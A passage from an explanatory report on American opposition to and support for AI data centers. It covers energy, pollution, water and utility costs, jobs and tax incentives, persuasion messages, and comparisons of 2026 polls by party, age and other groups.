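The industry's main answer is to bring new power supplies with the data centers, as several companies promised in the pledge they signed at the White House. Operators are also trying to use grid connections more efficiently. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half the capacity they request, partly because they keep large reserves for failures and maintenance. At that rate, serving the average load of about 74 gigawatts forecast for 2030 would require 148 gigawatts of connections. Using connections more efficiently could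 reduce the need for new ones, but it would not reduce the electricity the servers use.

Electricity is mostly a regional concern. Moving a data center to the next county may spare one town the sight of it, but will do little to reduce demand on the power plants if both counties depend on the same ones. Location matters more when the grid has spare capacity at some sites but not others. Building design matters too, although efficient cooling does little to reduce the power that the servers themselves need.

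### Pollution and noise

Data centers can pollute the air near their buildings or the power plants that supply them. Many have backup diesel generators, which normally run only during outages and tests. But a large site may need dozens of them, and their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles that are harmful to breathe.

Some developers build their own power plants because the grid cannot supply enough electricity soon enough. Han and colleagues note that these plants are typically gas-fired. A gas turbine that supplies most of a site's power runs for far more hours than a backup generator, so nearby residents face exhaust and noise during normal operations.

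Engadget reports that a dispute over gas turbines at a Mississippi site of the company formerly called xAI led to a lawsuit. Such turbines can reduce a company's dependence on the grid while prompting local complaints about air pollution. The lawsuit alone does not establish that the turbines harmed anyone's health.

Much of the noise comes from cooling equipment. Fans push air through dry coolers or cooling towers and can produce a constant hum. Residents may notice it most at night, when there is less traffic to cover it. The sound depends on the type and number of fans, their direction, any barriers and the distance to the nearest home.

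Data centers can also pollute water. The water drained from cooling towers contains concentrated minerals and sometimes treatment chemicals. Most sites send it to a municipal wastewater plant, but the Water Foundation warns that water discharged into the environment can carry heat and contaminants into streams.

U.S. data centers used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. U.S. power plants emit an average of about 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so if data centers used average grid power, they caused roughly 70 million metric tons of emissions. The actual total depends on which plants supplied them. This estimate excludes carbon dioxide from building data centers and pollutants that affect people nearby.

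Technology companies have invested in new nuclear power, which produces electricity without carbon emissions, the journalists McDermott and Sanders report. But the companies have also quietly scaled back their goals for cutting carbon pollution. New reactors take years to build, so they offer little immediate relief to people living near gas turbines. The White House pledge could increase the use of diesel generators, because companies promised to make them available to the grid in emergencies. Running them might prevent a blackout but add exhaust near the site.

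Noise and generator exhaust are local problems, and they depend more on a data center's design than its electricity use does. A developer can choose quieter fans, cleaner generators or a site farther from homes. Pollution from distant power plants spreads over a region, while carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it. The 16% of opponents who mentioned pollution could have been thinking of any of these.

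### Utility bills

A new data center can raise other customers' electric bills in two main ways. The first is the cost of expanding the grid. The utility builds lines and substations, then asks state regulators to let it recover the cost, usually with a profit, from its customers over many years. If the data center's payments don't cover its share, households and other businesses pay the rest. They may also have to pay if the utility builds the equipment and the developer then cancels the project or closes the data center early.

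Data centers can also raise bills by making power scarcer, even in towns where no new power lines are built. In many regions, utilities buy electricity in a market where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price paid to every plant. When a data center adds to demand, a more expensive plant may have to run. Utilities may also pay plant owners to keep capacity available for the busiest hours, and that price tends to rise when demand grows faster than companies can build plants.

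Higher demand does not always raise rates. Many grid costs stay the same when customers use more electricity, so a large new customer can help pay for existing equipment. If a utility spends $100 million a year to supply 1 billion kilowatt-hours, its average cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year, that average falls as long as supplying them costs less than $25 million.

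| Extra yearly cost of serving the data center | New average cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| $15 million | 9.2 cents |
| $25 million | 10 cents |
| $40 million | 11.2 cents |

If everyone pays the average, existing customers benefit as long as the new electricity costs less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply. If it costs more, their rates go up. Customers are more likely to benefit when the utility has spare capacity than when it must quickly build new plants and lines. Regulators can change who pays by setting a separate rate for the data center.

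Electricity prices rose 6.1% nationally in the year to April 2026, nearly twice the rate of overall inflation, according to the Washington Examiner. Data centers may have contributed, but the figure doesn't isolate their effect. Utilities also have to replace old equipment, pay for fuel and protect the grid from storms and wildfires, which can involve stronger poles, buried cables and more tree clearing. Customers pay for these measures whether or not there is a data center nearby.

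Prices rose 2.1% in one month. Data centers take years to plan and build, so it is hard to attribute such a sudden rise to them, although a new rate can take effect all at once after costs have built up for a long time. To estimate data centers' contribution, researchers need to compare the actual cost of the grid with its likely cost without them. Comparing prices in states with many and few data centers isn't enough, because developers may choose states where electricity is already cheap.

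Similar problems affect water bills on a smaller scale. Han and colleagues report that Newton County, Georgia, expects water rates to rise 33% over two years unless it finds outside funding. Rates there normally rise about 2% a year. The increase would pay for upgrades to serve large new industrial customers and future growth, so the data center request may not account for all of it.

The cost could be large for a single community. Han and colleagues estimate from 17 water projects around the country that each additional million gallons of daily capacity costs $10 million to $40 million. At that price, the 6 million gallons requested in Newton County would cost $60 million to $240 million. Most of this expense comes from meeting peak demand, so a data center that needs water for only a few weeks a year can still require costly upgrades.

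Developers can prevent these costs from reaching residents by paying for the work themselves. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and wastewater improvements in return for about 640,000 gallons of daily capacity. Another company has promised up to $400 million for public water infrastructure around its data centers in Louisiana.

The White House pledge makes a similar promise for electricity, but it is nonbinding, so protection depends on the rates state regulators approve and the contracts utilities sign. Charging a company for the substation beside its building is also easier than working out how much it has raised power prices across a region.

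Water bills depend mainly on the local system, while electric bills depend on a utility's service area and the wider power market. A household across the road from a data center may see no increase because the developer paid for the upgrades, while another may pay more for electricity because of data centers in a neighboring state.

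## Why do supporters want them?

People who favor an AI data center in their area mostly hope for jobs. In Gallup's April survey, two-thirds of them gave an economic reason, and 55% mentioned job opportunities. Only 13% mentioned tax revenue. Others named housing and infrastructure development or general economic benefits, Jones reports. Smaller shares mentioned what AI could do for technology or for them personally.

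If support in April was close to March's 27%, these percentages are based on only about 555 people. The margins of error below use the same design effect as before.

| Reason | Share of supporters | People | Margin of error | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any economic benefit | about 67% | 370 | ±5 | 18% |
| Jobs | 55% | 305 | ±5 | 15% |
| Tax revenue | 13% | 70 | ±4 | 4% |

If support was only 20% in the April web survey, there were about 410 supporters, and the margin of error for the jobs figure would be about 6 points. Jobs would still be far ahead of tax revenue as a reason for support.

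### One main benefit, many complaints

Supporters gave much more similar reasons than opponents did. Jobs were named by 55% of supporters, while the most common specific complaints among opponents, water and energy, were named by 18% each. That 37-point difference is well above its margin of error of about 6 points. The difference is smaller for broad categories, with 67% of supporters citing economic benefits and 50% of opponents citing use of resources.

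Some of the contrast may come from how people word their answers. A supporter can just write "more jobs", while an opponent who thinks a data center uses too much could mention water, power or farmland. There are also far more opponents than supporters, so the opponents who mentioned water make up about 13% of all adults, nearly as many as the supporters who mentioned jobs.

Supporters cited jobs in their area, while 12% of opponents worried that AI would replace human workers.

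Tax revenue may matter more to supporters than the 13% suggests. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 people, including opponents, what would be on their minds if a company proposed a data center nearby. About 27% chose more jobs, and about 27% chose more tax revenue. People seem more likely to pick the tax benefit from a list than to think of it themselves.

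Most Americans do not associate data centers with local jobs. In January, 25% thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 23% thought they were mostly good for local tax revenue, according to the Pew Research Center. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* that the share who called them mostly bad for jobs rose from 15% to 24% by August, and the share who called them mostly bad for tax revenue rose from 12% to 21%.

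*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to consider a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within 10 miles of their home and write down what came to mind. A third of those assigned the warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. For the data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those doubted there would be many or had some other reservation. With about 200 people in each group, the difference of roughly 18 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

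People in the same experiment expected a data center to help the country more than their state, and their state more than their town. None of the other buildings produced this pattern. People's willingness to accept a project depended heavily on whether they expected it to benefit their own town or city.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. Electricians, pipefitters and other workers are on site for a year or more, then leave for the next project. The permanent staff includes technicians who replace failed equipment, people who maintain the cooling and power systems, and security guards.

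The hiring company Classet cites figures on data center jobs from Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. A typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build and employs about 1,500 construction workers at peak. Once open, a 250,000-square-foot facility employs about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors. According to Classet, Georgia had 28,350 data center construction jobs in 2025 and 5,471 permanent ones.

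Most of the jobs in industry estimates are also temporary. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta formed, projects 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones, according to CBS News. The permanent jobs would average about 155 for each of the roughly 4,500 operating and planned sites in Pew's count.

Some companies promise more jobs. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), an Oracle executive says each site typically has more than a thousand permanent employees as operations grow. A large campus with many buildings could employ far more people than the facility JLARC described, but Oracle's figure is more than six times the average implied by the American Edge projection.

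Large job promises can blur the difference between permanent and construction work, as with Stargate, the data center venture led by OpenAI. In early 2025, President Trump said it would create more than 100,000 jobs almost immediately. Shein (2025), in *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth*, quotes the Wall Street Journal reporter Tom Dotan's reply that data centers "just don't employ that many people". The promise would be much easier to meet with temporary construction jobs than with permanent ones. At 50 permanent workers per building, 100,000 jobs would require 2,000 buildings, but at 1,500 construction workers each, they would require only 67 buildings under construction at once.

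### What happens to local employment?

Counting only the people who work in a data center misses any jobs it creates at other businesses. But comparing places that have data centers with places that don't can overstate the number of jobs they create, because companies tend to build where the economy is already growing.

In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright try to avoid this problem by comparing places that got data centers with places where companies announced one and then canceled it. A place that nearly got a data center probably had similar land, power and growth to one that did. They combined data on about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects with county employment and wage records from 2003 to 2024.

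In the decade after an area's first large data center opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, relative to areas with canceled projects. Both industries are small, so these increases amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%. The rise in home prices is some evidence against opponents' worry about property values, although a county's average could rise even if homes on the streets closest to a site lost value.

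Telecommunications jobs increased around "hyperscale" data centers, which large technology companies build for their own use, because these sites need high-capacity fiber lines and network centers. The increase did not appear around "colocation" data centers, whose owners rent space to other companies that may have no staff in the area.

The comparison depends on only 52 canceled projects, and some companies may have canceled because local conditions had worsened. Bahar and Wright have revised their findings on employment, wages and home prices since an earlier version that covered about 770 data centers. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but its estimate is well below what those companies' advocates claim.

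Supporters can reasonably answer that temporary jobs still matter. Wright told CBS News that construction can bring money into a local economy. In a region where companies keep building, crews may also move from site to site for years. But a county with a single project will lose most of the jobs when the data center opens. CSIS's *Powering Innovation* concludes that data centers generate less business for other local companies than factories do, because they employ few people and buy less from local suppliers. It forecasts that their lasting benefits will come partly from tax revenue instead.

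### How data centers are taxed

A data center can produce three main kinds of tax revenue:

- property tax on the land and building, which usually goes to the county, city and school district
- property tax on equipment, in places that tax it
- sales tax on servers and other purchases, which goes mainly to the state.

Taxes on equipment matter because AI servers can cost more than the building that holds them. If a company installed $1 billion of servers in a county that taxes equipment at 2% of its value, the county would collect $20 million in the first year. The annual tax would fall to $10 million if the servers lost half their value over the next few years and the company didn't replace them.

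State and local governments often give up some of this money to attract projects. Sales tax exemptions are the most common incentive for data centers, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. If the sales tax were 6%, an exemption would save the company $60 million on the same servers, and it would save again each time it replaced them. An abatement reduces property tax for a set period. If the county in the example abated half the equipment tax, it would collect $10 million in the first year instead of $20 million.

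The industry argues that the exemption doesn't really cost the state revenue. If the company would otherwise have built in another state, the first state would have collected no sales tax from it anyway, and with the exemption it gains whatever other taxes the company pays. Critics reply that many companies would have come without the exemption, in which case the state loses the full $60 million and gains nothing extra.

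Bahar and Wright's results support the critics on the largest projects. In counties with hyperscale sites, incentives equal about 2% of construction investment, and companies choose locations mainly for power, land and fiber lines. In counties with colocation sites, incentives equal 62% of investment and could affect the decision much more, but those sites create the fewest jobs.

### Virginia's gains and losses

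Virginia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2008. To qualify, a company must invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to SEJ's *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The state's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) covers the results for companies that used the exemption.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
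|---|---|---|
| Operators reporting a tax benefit | 48 | 56 |
| Total jobs | 7,955 | 9,395 |
| Jobs added | 1,197 | 1,610 |
| Total investment | $32.0 billion | $48.6 billion |
| Exempt equipment and software | $21.7 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Tax benefit | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

Companies added one job for every $30 million they invested in 2025. More than two-thirds of the money went to exempt equipment and software, which explains why the investment produced so few jobs. The year's tax benefit works out to about $207,000 for each job the companies reported, including jobs that already existed.

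Supporters of the industry cite a much larger number, about 74,000 jobs in Virginia. A total that large presumably includes construction workers, suppliers and people at businesses where those workers spend their pay.

The state does recover some of the money. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites JLARC's estimate that every dollar of revenue forgone through the exemption generated about 48 cents in additional state revenue. Data centers saved $928.6 million in sales tax in fiscal year 2023. Applying JLARC's return to that year gives:

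- revenue forgone: $929 million
- revenue gained: 0.48 × $929 million = $446 million
- net cost: $483 million

The tax benefit has since doubled, so the net cost probably has too, unless the return improved.

JLARC's 48 cents covers only state revenue, so it leaves out much of what local governments gain. Loudoun County, outside Washington, D.C., has hundreds of data centers and has cut property taxes by 30%, according to Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026). Taxes on data centers also help fund Virginia schools (Stan, *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building*, 2026). The tax revenue gives Loudoun homeowners a good reason to support the industry.

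But the county with the data centers collects the property tax, while the whole state loses sales tax. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group critical of the exemption, argues that local revenue does not replace what the state gives up. Five companies received 82% of the savings from the exemption in 2023.

The Virginia Senate proposed ending the exemption in January 2027, which would have raised an estimated $1.9 billion for state and local governments over two years. The industry warned that this could halt investment, and lawmakers kept the exemption. The Spokesman-Review reports that in a Washington Post-Schar School poll of 1,101 registered voters in Virginia, 67% favored ending it. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs had fallen from 61% in 2023 to 37%.

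Residents in other states may not be able to do this calculation. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found that 14 states do not properly disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to The Answer San Diego's *Poll*.

### Can information change people's minds?

If people oppose data centers because they don't know about the jobs and tax revenue, telling them might increase support. The Rainey Center tested several messages in an online survey of 1,010 registered voters in May. The center is a policy organization that favors building data centers with conditions such as community benefits and clean energy. Its *Data Centers* (2026) names no outside sponsor, so readers can't tell whether a company with an interest in the results helped pay for it.

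Voters read each message and said whether it made them more or less supportive. The net effect is the share who said more supportive minus the share who said less supportive.

| Message | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Critics have spread lies, and new data centers bring their own power and recycle water | +37 |
| Data centers pay large amounts in taxes, which lowers neighbors' property taxes | +36 |
| Construction creates blue-collar jobs that don't require a degree | +35 |
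| Modern data centers recycle water, and some reuse it for up to 10 years | +31 |
| China will win the AI race if the United States doesn't invest | +30 |

The Rainey Center concludes that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts", but its method can't show that. The Center describes no control group that answered the same questions without reading its favorable messages, and it relied on voters to report how their own views had changed. People may call themselves "more supportive" because a message sounds agreeable, even if they would still vote against a data center. Each voter also read many messages, so one could have influenced the response to the next.

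Some voters who became more supportive may already have favored data centers. On the water message, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said they were less supportive. Earlier in the survey, 29% of voters had a favorable view of data centers. If all of them were among the 37%, only 8% of voters would have become more supportive after starting out neutral or unfavorable. The survey did not include a second question about overall opinion at the end, so that share could be anywhere from 8% to 37%.

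The water message also doesn't mention that some sites with closed loops still evaporate water outdoors. Voters who knew this might respond differently.

Sixty percent of voters thought AI would destroy jobs, and only 19% thought it would create them. Counterarguments, including the point that AI creates work building data centers, did little to change their views. Promises of local jobs may not reassure people who expect AI to eliminate many more.

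A better test would show a message to only a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this, which randomly assigned people to one of four conditions and measured their views before and after. But the experiment compared kinds of community investment, not facts about jobs or taxes.

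Researchers could measure the appeal of each benefit separately with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary projects whose features vary at random. One project might bring 50 jobs and a tax cut, and another 200 jobs and no tax cut. Heering and Voeten used this method in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* to study data centers in Germany.

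Arguments about jobs may also lose much of their appeal when people hear the other side. The climate group CCAN Action Fund published *New Polling on Virginians Views of Data Centers and Rising Energy Costs* to support limits on data centers. For the survey, the polling firm Global Strategy Group asked 800 likely Virginia voters in December 2025 to choose between two statements. Only 30% chose the one about 74,000 jobs and $9 billion a year for the economy, while 68% chose the one about data centers bringing no lasting economic benefits. The second statement also mentioned higher costs and pollution, so voters could have chosen it for those reasons. The survey's wording favored its sponsor's side as clearly as the Rainey Center's messages favored construction.

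A direct financial benefit produced a larger reported change than any of these arguments. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 31% of voters supported new AI data centers in their community and 44% opposed them. When he asked about data centers that would reduce property taxes by 10%, support rose to 59% and opposition fell to 18%, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). The second question presented the tax cut as certain, but a real project may not deliver it, particularly if the county has already given the developer an abatement.

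## Do later surveys and votes show the same divides?

In June 2026, the University of Virginia published a survey with almost the same question that Gallup had asked in March. More than 3,200 adults said whether they would favor or oppose "a new data center in your local area to support artificial intelligence". The main difference was that people could choose "no opinion", which was not one of the four answers Gallup offered.

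In total, 65% of respondents were opposed (66% in the university's chart), including 45% who were strongly opposed. 2,642 people did not support a data center, so about 18% were in favor and about 16% had no opinion.

Strong opposition was close to Gallup's 48%, so the "no opinion" option seems to have attracted mainly people with mild views. Support was about 9 percentage points lower than in Gallup's survey, while total opposition was only 5 or 6 points lower. The added option probably explains only part of the drop in support, because support was also falling in other polls that spring.

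As in Gallup's survey, Democrats were the most opposed, followed by independents and then Republicans. Majorities of every party group and age group were opposed, and opposition was especially intense among young adults. The university doesn't give percentages for these differences, so its survey supports the order of the groups but can't be used to check the size of the gaps.

### Opponents' words and their price

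The researchers also asked people to explain their views in their own words. "Water" and "power" were the two most common words among opponents in both parties, which is evidence that Republican and Democratic opponents share many complaints. Democrats used the word "environment" more, but this may partly be a difference in vocabulary, since a Republican who writes about water may be describing the same problem. Word counts can also mislead because "power" could mean electricity or the influence of technology companies.

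People who did not support a data center then said how large a one-time tax rebate a company would have to give every local resident to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would accept only a rebate above $1 million.

| Household income | Median acceptable payment |
|---|---|
| Under $75,000 | $10,000 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Over $150,000 | $50,000 |

The higher price among wealthier people is more likely to reflect their income than stronger objections, since $10,000 matters less to a household that earns $200,000 a year. In Gallup's survey, the highest income group was slightly less opposed than the others.

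The university estimates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. If people did as they said, support would rise from about 18% to about 59%, because half of the other 82% would switch. But the question was hypothetical. Some people may have asked for more than they would accept, and others might take the money and still vote against the project.

Cole reports that in the university's later experiment on four kinds of building, people were less willing to live near a data center than a nuclear plant, as in Gallup's survey. Respondents also answered questions about the companies behind each building, such as whether they would break promises or hurt the community to get ahead, and rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four. This distrust could explain why promises of jobs and new power plants have done little to reassure people.

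### Results from other pollsters

Other pollsters' national results for 2026 vary widely, partly because their questions differed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from about the same time as Gallup's. The center repeated the question that summer for *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Politico's pollster, Public First, asked in January and July about a data center within three miles of people's homes. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports the July results.

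CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) and YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) report polling from June and August. Pew's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) covers opinions on the effects of data centers, and Kennedy reports the results of Pew's summer survey. The AP-NORC poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) was about AI's environmental impact.

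| Survey | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20; 1,330 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 49% opposed, 21% in favor, 30% neutral |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adult citizens | Same | 61% opposed, 14% in favor, 25% neutral |
| Politico | Jan. 16–19; 2,093 adults | A data center within three miles | 28% opposed, 37% in favor, 36% neutral |
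| Politico | July | Same | 41% opposed, 24% in favor |
| CBS News | Published June 24 | A data center in your area | More opposed than in favor |
| YouGov | Aug. 28–31 | Data center construction in your community | Nearly two-thirds opposed |
| Pew Research Center | Jan. 20–26; 8,512 adults | Effects of data centers | 39% called them mostly bad for the environment |
| Kennedy (Pew) | July 20–Aug. 9; 10,548 adults | Same | 54% called them mostly bad for the environment |
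| AP-NORC | Published Sept. 16 | Environmental impact of AI | More concern than a year earlier |

In Pew's summer survey, a majority also said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center operating in their own area.

A survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, got a very different result. Axios reports that 38% of its respondents would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. But 49% supported a moratorium on new construction and 16% opposed it, so some people evidently wanted a pause even though they did not object to a data center nearby.

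Answers could also depend on how close the imagined data center is. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares three pollsters who asked about a data center "in their area", "in their community" and "within 10 miles of your home", and finds less support as the distance shrinks, though the pollsters also differed in other ways. Politico asked about the shortest distance, three miles, but found much less opposition than Gallup did with "in your area". Politico's question included other things that could be built nearby, such as highways and shopping malls, and let people stay neutral.

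### Why did Annenberg find only 49% opposed?

The Annenberg survey that ended in March found 49% opposed, compared with 71% in Gallup's poll. Gallup conducted all its interviews during Annenberg's survey period, so events can't explain the difference.

Most of the difference comes from the neutral answer. In the Annenberg survey, 30% neither supported nor opposed new data centers, while only 3% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. Among respondents who took a side, the two results are almost the same.

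| Survey | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| University of Virginia, published in June | 66% | about 18% | about 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 81% |

For example, if Annenberg's neutral respondents had been forced to choose and had split like the other respondents, 70% of them would have been opposed, raising total opposition from 49% to 70%.

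In the summer surveys, about four in five people who took a side were opposed, whether the neutral option was "no opinion" or "neither". Opposition among people who took a side therefore seems to have grown by 7 to 11 points.

Strong opposition was 48% in Gallup's survey and 31% in Annenberg's. The neutral answer doesn't explain this difference as well, because people who are strongly opposed should have little reason to choose "neither". Part of the gap may exist because Gallup interviewed people by telephone, while most of Annenberg's respondents answered online. People who hear a list of answers tend to pick the last one more often than people who read it, and Gallup's list ended with "strongly oppose".

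Gallup had also just asked its respondents about pollution and energy, and its question linked the data center to AI. Any of these differences could have turned mild opposition into strong opposition, so the 48% may overstate how many people held a firm view in March. However, strong opposition in the Annenberg survey had reached 44% by the summer.

### Party differences in later polls

Gallup's 12-point party gap in total opposition was only slightly larger than its margin of error, but later polls make it much more believable. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed, a 15-point gap with a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points, depending on how the center counted people who lean toward a party. Volcovici and Lange report a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in which two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data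 center in their community.

Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate news site Heatmap, found a similar difference in August. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the results as net support, meaning support minus opposition.

| Group | Net support, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Democrats | −75 |
| Independents | −65 |
| Republicans | −43 |
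| Rural voters | −63 |

The party gap here is 32 points, but net figures make gaps look larger because a one-point shift from support to opposition changes the net figure by two points. If few people were undecided, the gap in total opposition was about 16 points.

Independents are harder to compare. In both Heatmap's and Gallup's polls, they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 53% of them were opposed, about the same as Republicans. This is probably because Annenberg counts people who lean toward a party with that party, as it did in its spring survey. The remaining independents would mostly be people with little attachment to either party, who may follow politics less and choose "neither" more often.

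This fits the earlier guess that independents who lean Republican are more opposed than people who call themselves Republicans. If independents who lean toward neither party are not unusually opposed, the high opposition among Gallup's independents must come from those who lean toward a party.

In Pew Research Center's January survey, which counted leaners with their party, liberal Democrats held much more negative views than other Democrats.

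| Group | Mostly bad for the environment | Mostly bad for home energy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 66% | 57% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 38% | 35% |
| All Republicans | 31% | 33% |

Moderate and conservative Democrats were much closer to Republicans than to liberal Democrats. On energy costs, they hardly differed from Republicans, so liberals accounted for nearly all of the gap between the parties. Republicans' views varied little with ideology. Pew asked about the effects of data centers, not about building one nearby, but the same division among Democrats could explain the stronger opposition Gallup found in their party.

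### Age, sex and where people live

Later surveys show a clearer age divide than Gallup's did. In Annenberg's summer survey, opposition was 70% among adults under 30 and 57% among those 65 and older, a 13-point gap with a margin of error of about 10 points. Pew found a larger gap in January, when 54% of adults under 30 and 26% of those 65 and older thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. That 28-point gap is wider than the 19-point gap between the parties on the same question.

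Gallup's results don't contradict this. Gallup found a 5-point difference between young and old, but given the margin of error, the true gap could have been as large as 14 points. Its age groups were also broader, which would hide some of the difference between the youngest and oldest adults.

Women were again less favorable than men in Politico's January poll. Plautz and Marshall report that 58% of men and 41% of women supported building more data centers around the country. When the question mentioned Trump and AI, support fell by 15 points among women and 12 among men. That three-point difference is too small to show that women reacted more strongly.

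Men's greater familiarity with data centers doesn't explain why they oppose them less than women do. Pew found that men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about data centers, but people who had heard a lot were more negative. For example, 67% of them thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of people who had heard only a little. If men and women differed only in how much they had heard, men should be more opposed.

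Heatmap's results also match Gallup's finding that rural areas differ little from other areas. Rural voters' net support was −63, close to the national average of about −61 estimated by weighting the three party groups by their usual sizes.

The evidence is mixed on whether living near a data center affects support for building more. In Politico's January poll, 53% of people who lived within a mile of one supported building another, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall think this may be because people in cities are used to data centers. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, says in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) that people are equally opposed whether they live near a proposed site or far from one. A finished data center that has caused no trouble may bother its neighbors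 less than a plan for a new one.

### Is the opposition really about AI?

The UVA National Security Institute concludes from its experiment that people are judging the AI industry as a whole when they judge a proposed data center. Annenberg's results suggest a more limited connection between views of data centers and views of AI. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%.

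People who use AI are also more hopeful about it without being much more willing to live near a data center.

| AI use in the past month | Expect a negative impact on the country | Oppose a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

If dislike of AI were the main cause of opposition, heavy users should be far less opposed than nonusers. The university's conclusion could still be partly right, because people can find AI useful but distrust the companies that build it. Annenberg's question about the country's future would not measure that distrust.

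### Has the party gap widened?

Comparing a pollster's results with its own earlier results on the same question is a better way to check whether the divides have stayed the same than comparing different polls. Setting Gallup's 12-point gap beside a 15-point or 20-point gap in another poll can't show whether the divide has changed, because the polls asked different questions and interviewed people in different ways.

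Politico's two polls provide the clearest evidence. BTW Media, a technology news site, gives both support and opposition by how people voted in 2024.

| Answer | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters opposed | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| Trump voters opposed | 26% | 33% | +7 |
| Gap in opposition | 7 | 20 | +13 |
| Harris voters in favor | 36% | 22% | −14 |
| Trump voters in favor | 45% | 34% | −11 |
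| Gap in support | 9 | 12 | +3 |

The gap in opposition grew by 13 points. If each poll included about 650 voters for each candidate and had the same design effect as Gallup's survey, the margin of error for that change is about 9 points. So the gap probably widened, though perhaps by only a few points.

The gap in support hardly changed. Support fell only 3 points more among Harris voters than among Trump voters, although Public First's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), describe the drop as particularly large among Democrats. The two groups differed more in how their neutral and opposed shares changed. Among Harris voters, opposition rose by more than support fell, so some people who had been neutral must have turned against data centers too. Among Trump voters, the neutral share grew by about 4 points, which suggests that some former supporters became unsure rather than opposed.

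Grouping people by their 2024 vote has an advantage over grouping them by party because people can't change how they voted, although a few may misremember it. If Republicans who dislike data centers stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party gap would widen even if nobody's opinion of data centers had changed.

The other repeated surveys are less informative about the gap. Annenberg's increase from 49% to 61% is well above its margin of about 5 points, and WHYY reports that opposition rose significantly in both parties. But the center's spring article does not break down the data center question by party, so we can't compare the 15-point gap in the summer with the gap in the spring.

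Annenberg did report party results in both surveys on a related question, whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. The share who thought so rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap went from 24 points to 22, so the parties were not moving apart on AI policy in general.

At Pew, the national share with negative views rose on all five effects.

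| Effect | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, summer |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life for people nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Some of this increase could come from people hearing about data centers for the first time. In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them, and Pew counted those people separately. Among the rest, about 52% (39 ÷ 75) thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment. If everyone had heard of them by the summer, and opinion among those who had heard of them had stayed the same, the national figure would have risen from 39% to 52% without anyone changing their mind.

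That can't explain the change on quality of life. The same calculation gives 40%, well below the 49% Pew found, so people who already knew about data centers must have become more negative, or those who had just learned about them were unusually negative. These national figures can't show whether Democrats or Republicans moved more.

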